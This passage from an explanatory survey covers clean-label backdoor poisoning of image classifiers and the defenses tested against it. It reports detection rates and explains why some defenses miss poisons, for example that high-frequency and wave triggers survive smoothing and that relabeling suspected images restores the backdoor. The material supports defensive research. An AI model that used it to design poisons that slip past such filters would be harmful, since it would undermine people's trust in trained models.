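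Narcissus is an exception, because its poisons start out with a higher loss than clean images, but this helps a filter only a little. In Zeng and colleagues' results, 18 of the 100 highest-loss images in the target class were poisons after five epochs of training, compared with the ten expected in a random draw. Small-loss selection would therefore do better than chance if the defender applied it early enough, but deleting those 100 images would still leave 482 of the 500 poisons.

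Turner and colleagues' experiment also suggests a better filter. When they removed the trigger from the altered automobiles, the network's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so it had never learned to recognize them by their content. A model trained only on trusted images might give them a high loss even with the trigger, since it would not have learned to associate the trigger with a label. This filter would still have to separate the poisons from naturally difficult images, and it would not help against the wave pattern on randomly chosen images, because their content is as easy to recognize as before.

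### Finding the trigger instead of a wrong label

The comparison by Guo and colleagues included a clean-label attack called Freq, which adds a faint high-frequency pattern to images of the target class. Without a defense, it succeeded 99% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5% and 70% of the time at 0.3%. The table shows the share of poisons each method found and, in parentheses, the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

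| Method | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Label check alone | 0% (1%) | 0% (1%) |
| Decoupled training | 30% (51%) | 64% (49%) |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 93% (1%) | 1% (5%) |
| Progressive isolation | 91% (0%) | 0% (2%) |
| Adaptive splitting | 91% (49%) | 62% (49%) |
| Confusion training | 100% (56%) | 73% (67%) |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 100% (41%) | 100% (48%) |
| Distance check alone | 91% (2%) | 97% (2%) |
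| Both checks | 93% (3%) | 93% (3%) |

The label check found almost none of the poisons, as expected, since their labels were correct and there was no mismatch to detect. At the 5% rate, chance alone would have flagged 1% of the 2,500 poisons, or about 25. The check caught slightly fewer, perhaps because the trigger made the poisons look even more typical of their class.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates the images with the lowest loss, found 93% of the poisons at the higher poisoning rate. It looks for a pattern that the network learns unusually quickly, so the pattern has to predict the label, but the label doesn't have to be wrong. With only 150 poisons, the network learned the pattern more slowly, and the method found one or two of them, fewer than random selection would have.

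Decoupled training did worse than chance at the 5% rate, flagging 30% of the poisons and 51% of the clean images. It learns features without labels, which place a cat carrying the trigger near other cats. Those cats have the same label, so the poisoned image doesn't stand out as a dog labeled "cat" would. Freq's pattern also survives the cropping and recoloring used in self-supervised training, so the network can learn the trigger before it sees any labels. The final models classified more than 89% of triggered images as the target class at both poisoning rates, whereas ordinary training at the lower rate resulted in only 70%.

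Victim and Beneficiary, a defense that combines low-loss detection with semi-supervised training, found every clean-label poison but still produced a backdoored model. It removes the labels from suspected images but keeps the images in the training set. As in the attacks on unlabeled images, the network then correctly predicts "cat" for a cat image that carries the trigger, and training on that prediction restores the link between the trigger and the label. A defender therefore has to delete suspected clean-label poisons or make the network unlearn them.

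The distance check does the latter, and it was the most reliable single method in this test, probably because stamped cats form their own group, away from the trusted cats. Confusion training also became accurate when Guo and colleagues used 2,000 trusted images instead of 100. This method trains a backdoored network further on trusted images with random labels, which disrupts what it has learned about ordinary content. The images whose labels the network still predicts probably contain a trigger.

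### Triggers that look like natural features

All of these methods assume something about how a trigger differs from the rest of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that such an assumption is unavoidable. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing any labels. Networks trained on the result tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A collection of photographs could also contain many cats in hats by accident, and a detector that receives only the dataset can't distinguish that from an attack.

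An attacker may not even need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to predict "deer". They argue that these natural features would count as backdoors by most definitions.

The argument rules out a detector that works for every possible trigger. It leaves room for detectors with a reasonable assumption, and a wrong label is a particularly useful one because people can check it without knowing the trigger. When the labels are correct, the defender needs another assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be how well models predict the labels of images with a certain feature, on average, after training on $k$ other images that have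 it. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more example:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

A backdoor succeeds only if $g$ is low without poisons and high with all of them, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. If $g$ rises even more steeply for a natural feature, that feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have as much reason to worry about it.

To estimate these strengths on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models on random halves of the data and measured how each training image affected the predictions for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and deleted the 10% of images that appeared in them most often. In the stronger of two attacks with altered images, retraining on the remaining data raised accuracy on triggered test images from 42% to 85% and lowered clean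 accuracy from 87% to 85%.

Spectral signatures, which needs only one trained network, did equally well in that test. The new method had a clearer advantage when the attacker stamped the trigger on otherwise unaltered images. In the heavier of those two attacks, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 52% to 85%, while spectral signatures raised it to 72%. Training 100,000 models is impractical for most defenders, so the experiment is mainly evidence for the assumption.

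### Checking the image with a denoiser

Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, assume instead that a trigger behaves like noise. Their defense trains a network on the suspect data and makes two smoothed copies of every training image, using standard filters that average or take the median of similar or nearby pixels. If $v$ is the list of class probabilities for the original image and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are those for the copies, the score is

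$$\|v-v_1\|_1+\|v-v_2\|_1.$$

If the network gives a stamped cat a 98% probability of "cat" but only 30% after smoothing blurs the patch, the other classes gain the lost 68 points. The score counts both the loss and the gains, so this smoothed copy adds 0.68 + 0.68 = 1.36. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. The formula does not use the assigned label, and the method also works on mislabeled poisons. It found at least 94% of them in four attacks.

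The next table shows results for three clean-label attacks when the defender did not know the target class. In the hidden-trigger attack, the poisons are target-class images changed slightly so that their features resemble those of triggered images from another class.

| Attack | Dataset | Images deleted | Poisons found | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
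|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images with a patch | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 97.4% | 99.98% | 1.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Wave pattern | Traffic signs | 30% | 39.9% | 51.5% | 1.9% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Hidden trigger | ImageNet | 4% | 83.5% | 48.0% | 0% | 50.3% | 50.1% |

Deleting 20% of CIFAR-10 removed 94.7% of the 2,000 altered poison images, but the remaining 107 or so still gave an attack success rate of 53%.

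The method was hardly better than chance at detecting the wave pattern, since deleting 30% of the images at random would remove about 30% of the poisons. When it deleted 10% of the images, it found 9.5% of the poisons. A wide wave probably survives smoothing, and even if it didn't, the network could still recognize the sign underneath, so its prediction would change little. The attack success rate nevertheless fell to 1.9%, perhaps because the 89 remaining poisons were too few for such a weak trigger. Zhao and Lao did not test whether random deletion would have worked as well.

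The altered images in the table were also unusually easy to detect because their changes were up to four times the limit that Turner and colleagues set to keep the labels plausible. When Zhao and Lao reduced the changes to that limit, UltraClean found 76% of the poisons and the attack still succeeded 25.5% of the time. Smaller changes leave more of the original content for the network to use, so its predictions depend less on the patch and smoothing reveals less.
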